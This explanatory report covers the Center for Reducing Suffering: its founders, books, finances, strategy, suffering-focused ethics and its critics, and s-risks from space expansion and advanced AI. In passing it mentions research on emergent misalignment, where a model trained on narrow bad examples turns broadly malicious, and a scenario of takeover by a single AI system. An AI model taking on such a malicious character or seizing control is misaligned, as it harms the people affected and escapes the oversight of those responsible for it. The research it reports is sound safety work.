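# The Center for Reducing Suffering: its ethics, its research on worst-case futures, and its critics

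## What is the Center for Reducing Suffering, and how does it try to have an effect?

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is a small non-profit that researches how to reduce severe suffering, in particular by preventing futures that would contain it on an enormous scale. Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded it in 2020, according to the EA Forum's page *Center for Reducing Suffering*. (The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good.) CRS publishes books and essays, runs introductory courses and relies entirely on donations from individuals. Its home page, *How Can We Best Reduce Suffering?*, describes it as a think tank and highlights the worst outcomes that advanced AI or expansion into space could cause.

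The Center's work rests on a moral view, a worry about the future and a belief about how much the future matters. The moral view is *suffering-focused ethics*, a family of views that give special priority to reducing suffering but can also value happiness, fairness or rights. One member of this family is negative utilitarianism, which holds that we should act only to minimise total suffering, but most arguments for giving suffering priority do not depend on accepting it.

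An *s-risk* is a risk of future suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering so far. A standard example is the spread of something like factory farming to other planets. *Longtermism* is the view that effects on the long-term future should weigh heavily in what we do now. CRS combines longtermism with a suffering-focused view, though a person can hold either one without the other.

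The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) explains in its strategic plan how it chooses its focus. It gives priority to the worst-off and holds that suffering matters equally whoever experiences it and whenever it occurs. Its concern therefore extends to wild animals and possibly to invertebrates and artificial beings. CRS also holds an empirical belief that the long-term future contains the vast majority of sentient beings "in expectation", meaning once each possible future is weighted by its probability. It concludes that its main focus should be suffering in the long-term future. That conclusion also requires some confidence that people today can change the distant future for the better, which CRS itself lists among its main difficulties.

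### People and publications

Vinding has a degree in mathematics from the University of Copenhagen. According to the *Team* page of the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), Baumann worked as a quantitative trader at Jane Street Capital and did research on cooperative AI at University College London. Books have been the organisation's most visible product from the start. In May 2020, Vinding announced *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, which defends the moral view and discusses its implications. In 2022 he published *Reasoned Politics*, which applies the view to politics, and a collection, *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*. Baumann's introduction to s-risks, *Avoiding the Worst*, came out that November. In July 2024, Teo Ajantaival, then a CRS researcher, published *Minimalist Axiologies*, about theories of value on which there is no independent good to offset what is bad. Vinding's *Compassionate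 Purpose*, which CRS describes as ethics meeting self-help, came out in May 2026.

The essays have also changed over the same period. In 2022 Vinding used the CRS blog to reply in detail to academic philosophers, among them Toby Ord, Johan Gustafsson and Richard Yetter Chappell. Since late 2025 most posts have come from David Veldran, a philosophy doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, who writes short pieces for general readers on the blog and in a Substack newsletter. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2024) had planned this change, announcing in its review of 2024 that it would pursue more practical themes, more accessible writing and more community building.

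Teaching is part of that turn. CRS ran its first Intro to S-Risk Fellowship in 2024 and planned a second round for 2025, along with a fellowship on suffering-focused ethics. Both were delayed. Applications for the second s-risk round were still open in January 2026, and an online introductory course on suffering-focused ethics was under way by that July. *Compassionate Purpose* had also been due in 2025. The delays are perhaps unsurprising, since for most of 2025 CRS had a core team of three, made up of the founders and Alistair Webster, who handled communications.

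In late 2025 the team more than doubled when Ada Sevimli, Alistair Stewart, Zoé Roy-Stang and Veldran joined. Stewart joined to raise funds and build partnerships, and Roy-Stang to run operations and the fellowship. By the end of July 2026 Sevimli was no longer listed on the team page. Vinding, who wrote four of the six books named above, was still listed then but has since left. He writes on the *About* page of his own site that he decided in 2026 to leave CRS and pursue independent research.

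His departure makes it more important to distinguish CRS's views from those of individual authors. The strategic plan is CRS's position. The books carry their authors' names, and although CRS recommends *Suffering-Focused Ethics* and *Avoiding the Worst* to newcomers as background to its philosophy, not everyone at CRS may accept every argument in them. The distinction was already unclear before 2026. In 2025, Vinding posted two essays on his own site about cluelessness, the condition of having no reason to think an act makes the long-term future better rather than worse, and CRS counted both among its new publications when it appealed for money that winter.

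### Money

CRS has published financial reports for each year from 2021 to 2024. The last three give the following picture, in pounds sterling:

| Period | Donations | Spending | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 171,067 | 101,866 | 70,589 |
| 2023 | 102,550 | 110,760 | 60,760 |
| January to October 2024 | about 87,000 | 89,939 | 57,646 |

The Center for Reducing Suffering began 2022 with only £1,388 in hand. It spends nearly all its money on staff and hiring. In 2023, for example, it spent £110,760 in total, including £99,712 on salaries and £7,163 on paid work tests for job applicants.

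The donations figure for 2024 is inferred from the opening balance, spending and closing balance, because CRS's *2024 Financial Report* repeated the previous year's income line word for word. The mistake is minor, but few outsiders could catch one like it. CRS is a tax-exempt charity in the United States. Charity Navigator's page *Center for Reducing Suffering* gives it no rating because the public data required for one is missing. As of August 2026, the *Transparency* section of the CRS site had no financial report for 2025.

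The expansion of late 2025 increased the need for funding. In a fundraising post, the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) put its usual annual budget at about USD 125,000 and expected to need at least USD 200,000 for 2026. It had USD 75,000 in reserve and estimated that it would need at least USD 150,000 more to have a year's expenses in hand. The public goal in *CRS Fundraiser 2025* was USD 200,000, half of which would let CRS keep its key staff. The full amount would support the equivalent of three full-time people, a larger fellowship programme and more in-person outreach.

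A commenter on the fundraising post asked how seven people could work on a budget that some organisations would spend on one salary. A co-founder replied that many were part-time, making the team about five full-time equivalents, that pay was moderate, and that he needed no regular salary. USD 200,000 would support only three full-time equivalents, so some of the work must be unpaid or very low-paid. CRS therefore gets more done per dollar than its budget suggests, but it also depends more on the private circumstances of a few people.

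CRS says that its donors do not influence its aims. It has so far relied on individual supporters, but has been exploring applications for outside funding.

### From research to influence

CRS has too few staff to do much directly about the far future, and it does not claim otherwise in its strategic plan. It describes a chain of steps in which other people do most of the eventual work. Its theory of change (its account of how its activities lead to its goals) is an interactive chart, last updated in December 2025. Readers can click on each arrow to see the assumptions behind it and how confident CRS is in it.

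CRS's plan starts from three obstacles. Most people agree that suffering is bad, yet societies routinely ignore the interests of those without political power, such as animals and future generations. The long-term future is also hard to influence, because nobody knows what it will look like and there is little feedback on whether an effort is working. Finally, people who study how to improve the long-term future mostly focus on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss) or AI safety, so CRS believes the suffering-focused perspective is neglected.

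CRS's first step is to develop a research programme on how best to reduce suffering, spanning many academic disciplines. It says it does not much matter whether its own staff do the work. It then aims to share the results with people who might act on them, chiefly in the effective altruism and animal advocacy movements, hoping they will adopt some of the suggestions as their own priorities.

CRS also tries to build a community that will be able to act later. It wants future "suffering reducers" to be better placed than present ones, with more knowledge, good relations with other groups, healthy norms and a movement stable enough to last. It is wary of measuring this by headcount. CRS compares its approach of investing in people and ideas to patient philanthropy, the practice of investing money now to give more away later.

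CRS's strategy depends most on other people taking up its suggestions, which is also the step with the least evidence behind it. CRS gives the idea of reducing risks from malevolent actors as an example of such a suggestion, but says it can claim only part of the credit because Baumann wrote the article with David Althaus of another organisation. In its annual reviews, CRS counts outputs, such as 250 copies of *Avoiding the Worst* handed out at a London conference in 2024, more than 100 books at a Nordic one, and thousands of copies in all through digital and physical channels. These figures show that the books reach people, but not whether anyone changed a research agenda, a grant or a campaign as a result.

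### What it studies, and why it will not bet on one AI scenario

CRS groups its research under three headings: suffering-focused ethics, s-risks, and cause prioritisation. The work on ethics develops and defends suffering-focused moral views, because CRS holds that clarity about goals should come before any attempt to do good. CRS also studies how worst-case futures could come about and what might prevent them. Its work on cause prioritisation is meant to connect these abstract questions with practice by examining which problems and policies deserve effort now. In *Reasoned Politics*, CRS's main example of this work, Vinding argues for separating reflection on values from beliefs about facts, then works out what a suffering-focused approach would mean for politics.

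CRS describes itself as agnostic about how best to influence the development of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society fundamentally, because it is uncertain whether, when and in what form such systems will emerge. It does not want to organise its research around one scenario, such as a rapid takeover by a single AI system. This caution also reflects a general worry that people settle too early on a single priority and drop the alternatives. CRS cites psychological research suggesting this tendency, and it thinks the danger is acute in a field with countless hypotheses and hardly any feedback.

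AI has become more central to CRS's work, though the organisation remains officially agnostic about how to steer it. In 2026 CRS published blog posts on AI welfare, basic rights for AIs, the neglect of animals in AI governance, and whether people who want to reduce suffering should focus on AI at all. In July Veldran argued for suffering-focused AI governance. CRS also held an essay contest on space expansion and future suffering.

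This position is in some tension with the patient strategy of building capacity for later use. If transformative AI arrives within a few years and settles much of what follows, a community that develops over decades will mature too late to influence it. Uncertainty is a good reason to spread effort over several scenarios, but a weaker reason to spread it evenly, because only people working now can affect the early scenarios.

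### The Center on Long-Term Risk and other neighbours

Althaus, who wrote with Baumann about malevolent actors, was at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the organisation closest to CRS in purpose. CLR is older, and could already refer to more than a decade of research on reducing s-risks when it announced a change of director that took effect in January 2025. Both organisations have roots in suffering-focused ethics, and CLR still lists the case for it among the fundamentals on its site. Baumann's research on cooperative AI was also close to CLR's present subject.

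CRS is much smaller than the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR's *2025 Budget* lists expenses of £1,496,017, roughly ten times the goal of about £150,000 that CRS set for its 2026 fundraising. CLR set aside £153,365 for office, rent and utilities alone, slightly more than CRS's entire goal.

CLR has put its larger resources into a narrower field, worst-case risks from advanced AI. It works mainly on how to prevent conflict and promote cooperation where powerful AI systems interact. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes its researchers' experiments on language models. They contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment, the finding that a model trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour can take on a malicious character much more generally. This interests CLR because it thinks a malicious AI is especially dangerous from the standpoint of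 s-risk. CLR also does more theoretical work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave each at least as well off as it would otherwise have been, and so make failed negotiations somewhat less harmful. It is drafting policies on these for AI companies.

CRS treats conflict between AI systems as one danger among several. In its 2025 fundraising post, it also lists entrenched authoritarian rule, extremist ideologies, deliberate cruelty by people with advanced technology, the exploitation of sentient artificial beings and the spread of animal suffering into space. This breadth hedges against being wrong about AI, but the equivalent of about five full-time staff must cover all of it, along with the ethics and the outreach. CLR, by contrast, can point to follow-up work on emergent misalignment by OpenAI and Anthropic. CLR also keeps private much of its research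 on when to intervene, while CRS makes its books and essays free to everyone. CLR cut back its community building in 2025 after staff departures, just as CRS was expanding its own.

CRS also has looser allies. Brian Tomasik, whose website *Essays on Reducing Suffering* covers many of the same topics, advises CRS. Sentient Futures collaborates with it on programmes, and organised a 2025 London conference on AI, animals and digital minds with Stewart. The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, a Swiss group founded in 2016 that Olbios calls a "think-and-do tank", has a similar ethical aim.

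## Why give priority to suffering, and does the case hold up?

Vinding (2020) gives the fullest defence of CRS's priority on suffering in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, spending eight chapters on the moral question before turning to practice. His central claim is that reducing suffering should be a foremost priority. He also defends stronger claims about extreme suffering, which a reader can reject while keeping the central one. The philosopher Simon Knutsson and Vinding explain in a joint introduction to the subject that such views usually concern severe suffering rather than discomfort. Knutsson, who has also written on population ethics for the CRS site, made several of the main replies to critics.

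### Suffering and happiness are not mirror images

Some of Vinding's arguments assume only classical utilitarianism, the view that happiness and suffering are equal and opposite and that we should maximise happiness minus suffering. He argues that suffering can be more intense than happiness. He thinks hardly anyone would accept more than one day of the very worst suffering in return for ten years of the greatest bliss, a ratio of 3,650 to one. Suffering is also easier to cause, since a single fall can leave someone in pain for life, while no single event guarantees decades of pleasure. A classical utilitarian can accept all of this and conclude that money and effort usually do more good when spent on relieving suffering than on increasing happiness.

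A large enough future could meet the ratio of 3,650 to one and still contain an enormous amount of suffering. Vinding imagines a cosmic population of 10³² people, of whom 99.999999 per cent are extremely happy and the remaining 10²⁴ live in extreme suffering. Because the happy outnumber the suffering by about a hundred million to one, anyone who would trade a day of agony for ten years of bliss, and who treats trades between people like trades within a life, should welcome that future. To object to it, Vinding needs arguments that do not depend on quantity.

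One such argument is about urgency. Vinding follows Karl Popper, who held that suffering makes a direct appeal for help and that there is no comparable call to make a contented person happier. We rush an ambulance to someone in agony, but we would not send one to make a cheerful person happier, however large the improvement. Vinding concludes that reducing suffering should always come before increasing happiness. The example supports only a weaker claim about what we owe to people. Someone can agree about the ambulance and still think that a world with more joy is better.

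Another argument appeals to the common view that we have a strong reason not to create a miserable child but no comparable reason to create a happy one. The Center for Reducing Suffering uses Mars to test a related intuition. Many people are horrified by the suffering on Earth, but few are horrified that Mars contains no happiness. People can share both intuitions without accepting negative utilitarianism, for example if they hold that parents have rights and duties, or that only harm to actual people matters.

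Vinding also cites a Future of Life Institute survey of more than 14,000 people. Their most popular aim for a future civilisation was minimising suffering, ahead of maximising positive experiences. That suggests the priority has wide appeal, but the respondents were choosing an ideal, and few can have meant that no amount of happiness is worth any suffering.

### Happiness at someone else's expense

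Vinding next asks us to imagine torturing one person to entertain a crowd. If happiness can always outweigh suffering, the torture is right when the crowd is large enough. Most people recoil at this, but the reason may be the cruelty or the violation of the victim's rights. So Vinding keeps the act but changes its purpose to preventing the worse torture of many people. Torturing one person seems at least arguably justified for that purpose, but not for entertainment.

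This is a good test because it holds the cruelty fixed, but it leaves open whether people object to happiness as such or only to frivolous pleasure. Vinding therefore turns to Omelas, the city in a 1973 story by Ursula K. Le Guin, where everyone leads a rich and happy life except one child, who lives in squalor in a basement. He thinks many of us would refuse to create such a city, though he grants that some people's answer would depend on how many live there.

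None of this requires negative utilitarianism either. The argument concerns trade-offs between people, and a person may think it fine to suffer for her own later happiness but wrong to make others suffer for it. Vinding appeals to the philosopher Derek Parfit's compensation principle, on which benefits to someone already well off cannot make up for another person's burdens. But Parfit also believed that other people's good lives could compensate for some bad ones, a tension that Vinding himself points out. The principle may also be too strict. Vinding doubts that we may impose even a pinprick of real suffering on one person for another's pleasure, and such a rule would count against fireworks and holiday traffic, which predictably hurt someone.

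### Sympathy for intense suffering

The book's most distinctive argument is for what Vinding calls the principle of sympathy for intense suffering. The principle covers suffering that the sufferer finds unbearable, meaning that she cannot consent to it even when she tries her hardest. She must also judge, if only for a moment, that no positive good could outweigh it. Vinding holds that we should minimise such suffering before we pursue anything else.

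He supports this with real cases, including that of Dax Cowart, a pilot who was severely burned over two thirds of his skin in a gas explosion in 1973, when he was 25. Cowart repeatedly asked to die, but doctors treated him against his will for 14 months. He later earned a law degree, married and described himself as happy. He still wished he had been killed, because he thought no happiness could make up for what he had gone through.

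Cowart's testimony carries weight because he gave it when he was well. A standard objection is that people in agony overrate its importance, just as someone halfway through a bag of crisps overrates crisps, but that cannot explain his verdict. Vinding's principle goes further than Cowart's case, however, because it treats the judgement made in the worst moment as decisive even if the same person later disagrees. Vinding recognises that someone in ecstasy might judge, just as sincerely, that her joy outweighs any suffering. He doubts that such states exist and says that in a conflict we should side with whoever is worst off. The argument depends mostly on that choice, and a reader who would rather trust calm reflection need not accept it.

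The principle resembles negative utilitarianism, but one can accept it without being a negative utilitarian, because it ranks one kind of suffering above everything else without specifying what else has value. Vinding accepts the awkward consequence that, in theory, a split second of unendurable suffering is worse than any duration of intense but endurable suffering. He adds that in practice the two are hard to tell apart, and that long periods of intense suffering will almost certainly include unendurable moments.

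### Value without independent goods

A more radical way to defend the priority is to deny that happiness has any value of its own to set against suffering. Vinding explores this idea in his second chapter, drawing on Epicurus, Schopenhauer and some forms of Buddhism. On this view, a contented person who wants nothing is already in a perfect state, and pleasure matters because it removes cravings and troubles. *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives* (Ajantaival, 2021) sets out minimalist theories, on which one outcome is better than another only if it contains less of something bad, such as pain, craving, frustrated preferences or unmet needs. Negative utilitarianism bases a rule of action on a minimalist theory of value.

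One objection is that no life could then be worth living. Ajantaival answers by distinguishing what a life contains from its effects on others. Suppose a nurse undergoes ten units of hardship and spares her patients a thousand. Her life makes the world 990 units less bad, so it has a large positive value. Friendship, knowledge and good health can likewise have value by helping people prevent problems. Ajantaival thinks we miss this because philosophers compare lives "all else being equal", as if no life affected any other.

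This reply rebuts the charge that minimalists must regard every life as a loss. It is less convincing to anyone who thinks that a life can be good for the person living it. On this account, a hermit who is content for fifty years and affects nobody has a life no better than never having existed. Ajantaival accepts that implication and suggests that it seems strange only because we cannot really imagine a life without effects. The value of the nurse's life also depends on there being patients. If nobody had a problem, no life could have positive value.

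### A worked example

Minimalist theories do have a clear advantage when philosophers compare whole populations. Suppose World A has 1,000 people, each with a welfare of +100. World Z has 1,000 people in torment at −100, plus N people whose lives are barely worth living, at +1. Adding up welfare gives:

- World A: 1,000 × 100 = 100,000
- World Z: 1,000 × (−100) + N × 1 = N − 100,000

World Z ranks above World A once N exceeds 200,000. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and it still follows if happiness is replaced with knowledge, beauty or virtue. A minimalist counts only what is bad. If the people in World A have no troubles, World A contains no harm, while World Z contains 1,000 lives of torment, so World Z cannot rank higher however large N is.

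However, the example is shocking partly because the N extra lives are worth only +1 each. If they were wonderful lives at +100, World Z would have the higher total once N exceeded 2,000. Many people would accept 1,000 terrible lives among a large enough number of wonderful ones, but the minimalist would refuse at any number. The example is therefore stronger evidence against adding up tiny benefits than against the idea that happiness can ever offset suffering.

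Minimalists also have a problem with adding up small harms. If harms add, 101 lives at −1 are worse than one life at −100. Classical utilitarians must agree, so this gives them no advantage. But suppose each of the 101 people has joys worth +100 and one slight trouble worth −1. A classical utilitarian scores each life at +99. A minimalist disregards the joys, scores each life at −1, and prefers a world with a single person in torment at −100. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions*, Vinding discusses the large-scale version of this objection, a choice between a "near-perfect paradise" and a "small hell".

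Ajantaival mainly responds that rival theories have worse implications. One is "creating hell to please the blissful", in which new people are created in the worst possible misery so that a vast number of already very happy people can become slightly happier. Classical utilitarians who simply add up welfare must approve if the happy are numerous enough. That is a fair point against them, but it doesn't make the minimalist's preference for the small hell any easier to accept.

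### Putting some harms beyond addition

On a lexical view, one life of torment is worse than any number of lives with slight troubles, just as any word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B in a dictionary. This removes the problem, because the paradise is then better than the small hell, however large the paradise is.

Lexical views face a problem when we move from torment to slight trouble in small steps. One life at −100 seems less bad than some large number of lives at −99, which in turn seems less bad than some still larger number at −98. After 99 such steps, we reach an enormous number of lives at −1 that is worse than the single life at −100. Someone with a lexical view has to reject one of the steps, and wherever she does, she must hold that one life is worse than any number of lives that are only slightly better. The EA Forum post *Against Negative Utilitarianism*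 makes the same point with scalding water, which we can cool little by little until it is merely inconvenient.

*A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, by Thornley, presents a choice about good lives that also arises for bad ones. Either there is a sharp jump between two nearly equal lives, or a great many populations cannot be ranked against each other. Vinding offers three possible answers. The jump may fall where a person can no longer consent to her suffering, which would at least give a reason for it. The boundary may be blurred, as Knutsson suggests, just as no single hair separates bald people from people with full heads of hair. Or the badness of mild suffering may level off as more people experience it, so that the total never reaches the badness of torment. This last answer is hard to believe, because it implies that how much your headache matters depends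 on how many other people have one.

Vinding does not commit himself to any of the three, and they make lexical views defensible but leave them with difficulties. The most useful support comes from Thornley, who criticizes both sides. Thornley also argues that Archimedean views, on which enough small things always add up to outweigh a large one, face an analogous dilemma. This does not solve the problem for lexical views, but it weakens the dilemma as a reason to prefer Archimedean ones.

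### Ord and the gym

*Why I'm not a negative utilitarian* (Ord, 2013) became the standard critique. Ord, who helped found the effective altruism movement, argues from ordinary choices in which people accept some suffering for something good, such as going to the gym, working harder to afford nicer food or running for a bus to reach the theatre on time. All commonly held theories of wellbeing allow that these trades can improve people's lives, but absolute negative utilitarianism implies that they can never be right.

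In *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”*, Vinding (2022) replies that these activities also prevent suffering. Going to the gym, for example, spares people the effects of poor fitness and idleness. A post on the blog Thing of Things, *Toby Ord's Main Argument Against Negative Utilitarianism Is Correct*, quotes this reply and agrees with Ord.

Ord has the stronger argument on absolute negative utilitarianism. Exercise does prevent back pain, but Vinding's reply has to explain every case in which someone puts up with a nuisance for the sake of joy, including a person with no particular troubles who queues in the rain for a concert. Vinding can say that she would otherwise have been restless or bored, but if he says this every time, no behaviour could count as evidence against his view.

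The argument is much weaker against other suffering-focused views. The gym example involves only mild suffering and a trade within one life, so it has no bearing on whether some people may be tortured for the happiness of others. Even a lexical view avoids the objection if its threshold is well above the discomfort of a treadmill. Vinding also quotes Ord as conceding that, in practice, even a classical utilitarian seems to do better by concentrating on eliminating suffering than by giving happiness and suffering equal attention.

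Other replies to Ord question whether his essay is fair. Knutsson (2016), in *Thoughts on Ord's “Why I'm not a negative utilitarian”*, objects that Ord wrongly suggests that philosophers hardly support such views, and names several who have defended them or something close. The correction matters to readers who took Ord's essay as a survey of the field, but it does not answer the argument about the gym.

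### Would it be right to destroy the world?

The best-known objection is that, if only suffering counts, we should painlessly end all sentient life. Vinding writes that, under his principle of sympathy, pressing a button that did this would in theory be right if life would otherwise continue with the extreme suffering it contains. A button that removed the extreme suffering but preserved life could be even better.

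Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has the same problem, since it implies that we should kill everyone and replace them with happier beings if that would raise total welfare. The comparison succeeds, because anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism for approving of mass killing must also reject classical utilitarianism. But it does not show that either theory is right, and the parallel is imperfect. A classical utilitarian would kill everyone only if happier beings would replace them or if the future would otherwise hold more misery than joy. Someone who minimises extreme suffering should do it even in a paradise, if that were the only way to prevent a single hour of unbearable suffering.

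The practical replies are stronger. Vinding argues that any attempt to end life would probably fail and leave behind a less stable and less compassionate world, in which vast suffering would be more likely. The attempt would also destroy the trust that people who want to reduce suffering need from everyone else. Ajantaival adds that a minimalist aims for the least harm over all time, weighted by probability, rather than an empty world at any cost. These are good reasons for a negative utilitarian to oppose violence, but they depend on facts about our situation and would not apply to a button certain to end all life.

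The reply that does answer the button objection gives up the idea that only reducing suffering matters. Jamie Mayerfeld, a political theorist whom Vinding cites throughout the book, thinks that no amount of bliss can justify the lifelong torture of one being, and also that destroying sentient life would be wrong even if it were painless. A person can hold both views by accepting duties not to kill. Suffering-focused ethics includes more than the view that only reducing suffering matters, so most of its supporters can give this reply. The objection then applies only to those who reject all such duties.

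### MacAskill on making happy people

William MacAskill, another founder of effective altruism, argued in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* that creating people with good enough lives makes the world better. If he is right, human extinction would be a loss partly because of the happy people who would never exist, and preventing it could compete for priority with preventing suffering.

A familiar argument against being neutral about new lives compares three options: no child, a child with migraines, and a different child without them. If adding either child is neutral, then both outcomes are exactly as good as having no child, and so as good as each other. That is absurd, because the migraines make one outcome worse. The argument works against simple neutrality but not against minimalists, who avoid the contradiction by ranking the life with migraines below the life without them.

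Vinding (2022), in *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”*, makes a similar defense, saying that one of MacAskill's examples may show only that deprivation is bad for people who already exist. His more important complaint is that MacAskill doesn't address whether enough happy lives can outweigh lives of extreme suffering. Even if a new happy life is good, it does not follow that they can. Vinding uses the name "Astronomical Atrocity Problem" for the large-scale version of this question, which asks whether any amount of good could outweigh the unrelenting suffering of trillions.

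Vinding is right that the second claim needs its own argument, and MacAskill's readers need that argument before they can decide whether a vast future is worth having. He adds in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* that the classic defenders of utilitarianism, including Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, did little to justify the assumption either. But the lack of an argument doesn't show that the claim is false, so MacAskill could accept the criticism and still believe that happy lives outweigh terrible ones.

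### Can anything offset extreme suffering?

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues from principles about value that most people find plausible, rather than from horror at particular cases. He concludes that some lives contain suffering so deep that no amount of wellbeing in other lives can counterbalance it. According to an EA Forum summary of his paper *The Weight of Suffering*, he sees no prospect of giving up two of these principles, transitivity and separability. Transitivity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Separability means, roughly, that people unaffected by a choice should make no difference to which option is better. He finds completeness, the assumption that any two populations can be ranked, more open to doubt. One can avoid his conclusion by rejecting completeness, but only by accepting that some populations are neither better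 nor worse than each other, nor equally good.

In 2025, EA Forum users debated whether utilitarians themselves should accept this. One side argued, correctly, that maximising total welfare does not require putting happiness and agony on a single scale of ordinary numbers. We can, without contradiction, compare totals of extreme suffering first and use everything else to break ties. It is harder to settle whether this view is true. Its defenders imagined a purely self-interested being who fully understood every possible experience and had to live through all of them. They held that this being would refuse some tortures whatever it was offered in return. Critics thought it could rationally accept. Since nobody has had such knowledge, each side's answer mostly reflects the intuitions it already had.

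One critic raised a sharper objection to the view that some suffering is too intense for any happiness to outweigh. Let S be the most intense suffering that happiness can outweigh, and G a population good enough to outweigh it. Let S* be the mildest suffering that nothing can outweigh, which is only very slightly worse than S. Anyone who believes in such a limit must choose S together with G over S* together with a population a billion times better than G. They must make this choice however much everyone else would gain from the second option, even though the difference in suffering is barely noticeable.

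This is the most serious difficulty for people who think that happiness can make up for a headache but never for torture, and the replies so far only lessen it. We could treat the limit as a blurred range, or assign probabilities to where it lies, but somewhere in that range a modest difference in pain must still outweigh any gain, however large. Minimalists avoid this difficulty because they deny that happiness can outweigh even S, but they must then also deny that it can outweigh the headache. Rejecting every limit has a drawback too, since enough happiness elsewhere would then make the worst torture anyone could suffer acceptable.

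Mogensen's conclusion ranks populations, and a ranking alone does not determine what we should do. According to the summary, even if some future people will almost certainly experience suffering that nothing can offset, there may be other reasons to keep humanity going, such as the meaning its survival gives to the lives of people now.

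## What are s-risks, and how does advanced AI bear on them?

Someone who accepts that suffering deserves priority still has to choose which suffering to work on. In *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), Baumann argues for preventing s-risks. His *A typology of s-risks* (2018) reserves the term for risks of several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today, so even factory farming does not count as an s-risk that has already come true.

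An s-risk differs from an existential risk, although the two can overlap. Human extinction might involve fairly little suffering, while a flourishing civilisation that farmed sentient beings across the galaxy would contain a vast amount. Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, identifies two developments that Baumann thinks could cause suffering on this scale. Settling space would multiply the number of beings who can suffer. Artificial sentience, if possible, might make such beings cheap to create and profitable to use.

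### How astronomical suffering could come about

Baumann sorts s-risks by their cause. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a by-product of people or machines pursuing some other goal. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example, because the cheapest way to produce meat makes the animals miserable. A future AI system might run huge numbers of simulated minds to learn about human psychology or to predict a rival's behaviour, and those minds might be able to suffer.

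In an agential s-risk, someone intends the harm. The motive could be sadism, hatred of another group or revenge, and the harm could also follow from a threat made during a conflict. For example, a dictator could use advanced technology to torture enemies on a vast scale.

Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. An example would be wild animals suffering from hunger, disease and predation on many planets. Baumann would call the risk incidental if humans had brought the animals there. He worries least about natural s-risks because we have seen no sign of life elsewhere and have little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering.

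The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses the same categories. Baumann treats his examples as informed guesses. He warns that together they may account for only a small fraction of the danger, because some threats may be as hard to foresee now as the atomic bomb was for medieval scholars.

### Risk factors and malevolent leaders

If the worst scenarios are ones nobody has thought of, it makes sense to look for conditions that would make many scenarios more likely or more severe. Baumann calls these conditions risk factors. One is technology that develops faster than moral concern for the beings it affects. Another is political instability, which can start arms races and give dangerous people access to new weapons. A third is hostility between groups, because war tends to strengthen hatred and the wish for revenge, and each side may threaten something terrible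 to make the other give in.

Baumann has examined malevolence in powerful people more closely than any other risk factor. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann use the word for narcissistic, psychopathic and sadistic traits. They argue that such people often rise to power, and that dictators with these traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. Such a leader could also do lasting damage indirectly, by making international conflicts worse. With transformative AI, or with software copies of human brains, a single malevolent person might cause suffering that no past tyrant could have caused.

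Althaus and Baumann propose, among other things, developing tests of malevolence that people cannot cheat. This would be hard, because malevolent people are often skilled at deception and would have the most to gain from passing. The historical argument is also limited, because we know about Hitler's and Stalin's characters only because they gained power in particular circumstances, and we can't tell from the record how much less harm someone with a milder character would have done in the same position. Still, the proposal does not depend on any one forecast about technology, and few people, whatever their moral views, would object to keeping sadists out of office.

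### The case for focusing on the worst outcomes

Baumann argues for prioritizing s-risks. He starts from the premises behind CRS's focus on the long-term future, that suffering matters equally whenever it occurs and that most individuals will probably live in the future. He adds that s-risks have a non-negligible probability and that what we do now can change it. He then multiplies each outcome's probability by how bad it would be.

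Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the future will contain either 1,000 units of suffering, in the worst case, or 1 unit. The share of expected suffering that comes from the worst case depends on how likely that case is:

| Chance of the worst case | Expected suffering from the worst case | Expected suffering from the ordinary case | Share from the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.99 | 91% |
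| 0.1% | 1 | 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.9999 | 9% |

If the worst-case future in this example has a 1% chance of happening, it accounts for almost all the expected suffering, even though it almost certainly won't happen. If the chance is 0.01%, most of the expected suffering lies in the ordinary case, and little of the argument for concentrating on the worst case remains. According to Rozas, Baumann puts the probability of an s-risk at no less than 0.1%, the level at which the two cases contribute equally. Nobody can check that figure against past frequencies, because an s-risk is unprecedented by definition.

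The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that the probability is not tiny because astronomical suffering could arise in many separate ways. If ten independent ways each had a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 1%, and the worst case's share in the example would rise from 50% to 91%. But the ways are unlikely to be independent, because the same war or technology could lead to several of them. Each one also requires several things to go wrong together. For digital minds to suffer on a vast scale, such minds must be possible, people or machines must create them in enormous numbers, and they must go unprotected. If each of these had a 10% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 0.1%.

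Even if s-risks make up a large share of expected suffering, working on them may not prevent the most suffering. In the earlier 1% example, lowering the chance of the worst outcome from 1% to 0.99% would prevent about 0.1 units of expected suffering, while cutting suffering in the ordinary case by a fifth would prevent about 0.2. Baumann grants that long-term effects are very hard to predict and that our efforts may make little difference when many other people are also trying to shape the future. He replies that hardly anyone works on s-risks, so early efforts should do a lot of good. That is a fair reason to look for opportunities, though a problem can be neglected because there is little anyone can do about it.

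In *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, an essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding argues that the case for prioritizing s-risks does not depend on unusual values. Many people think we have strong reason not to create miserable lives but no comparable reason to create happy ones. On that view, an empty future is about as good as one full of happy people, at least as far as new lives are concerned. A future full of tormented people is far worse than either, so most of what is at stake in the long term is whether the worst futures happen.

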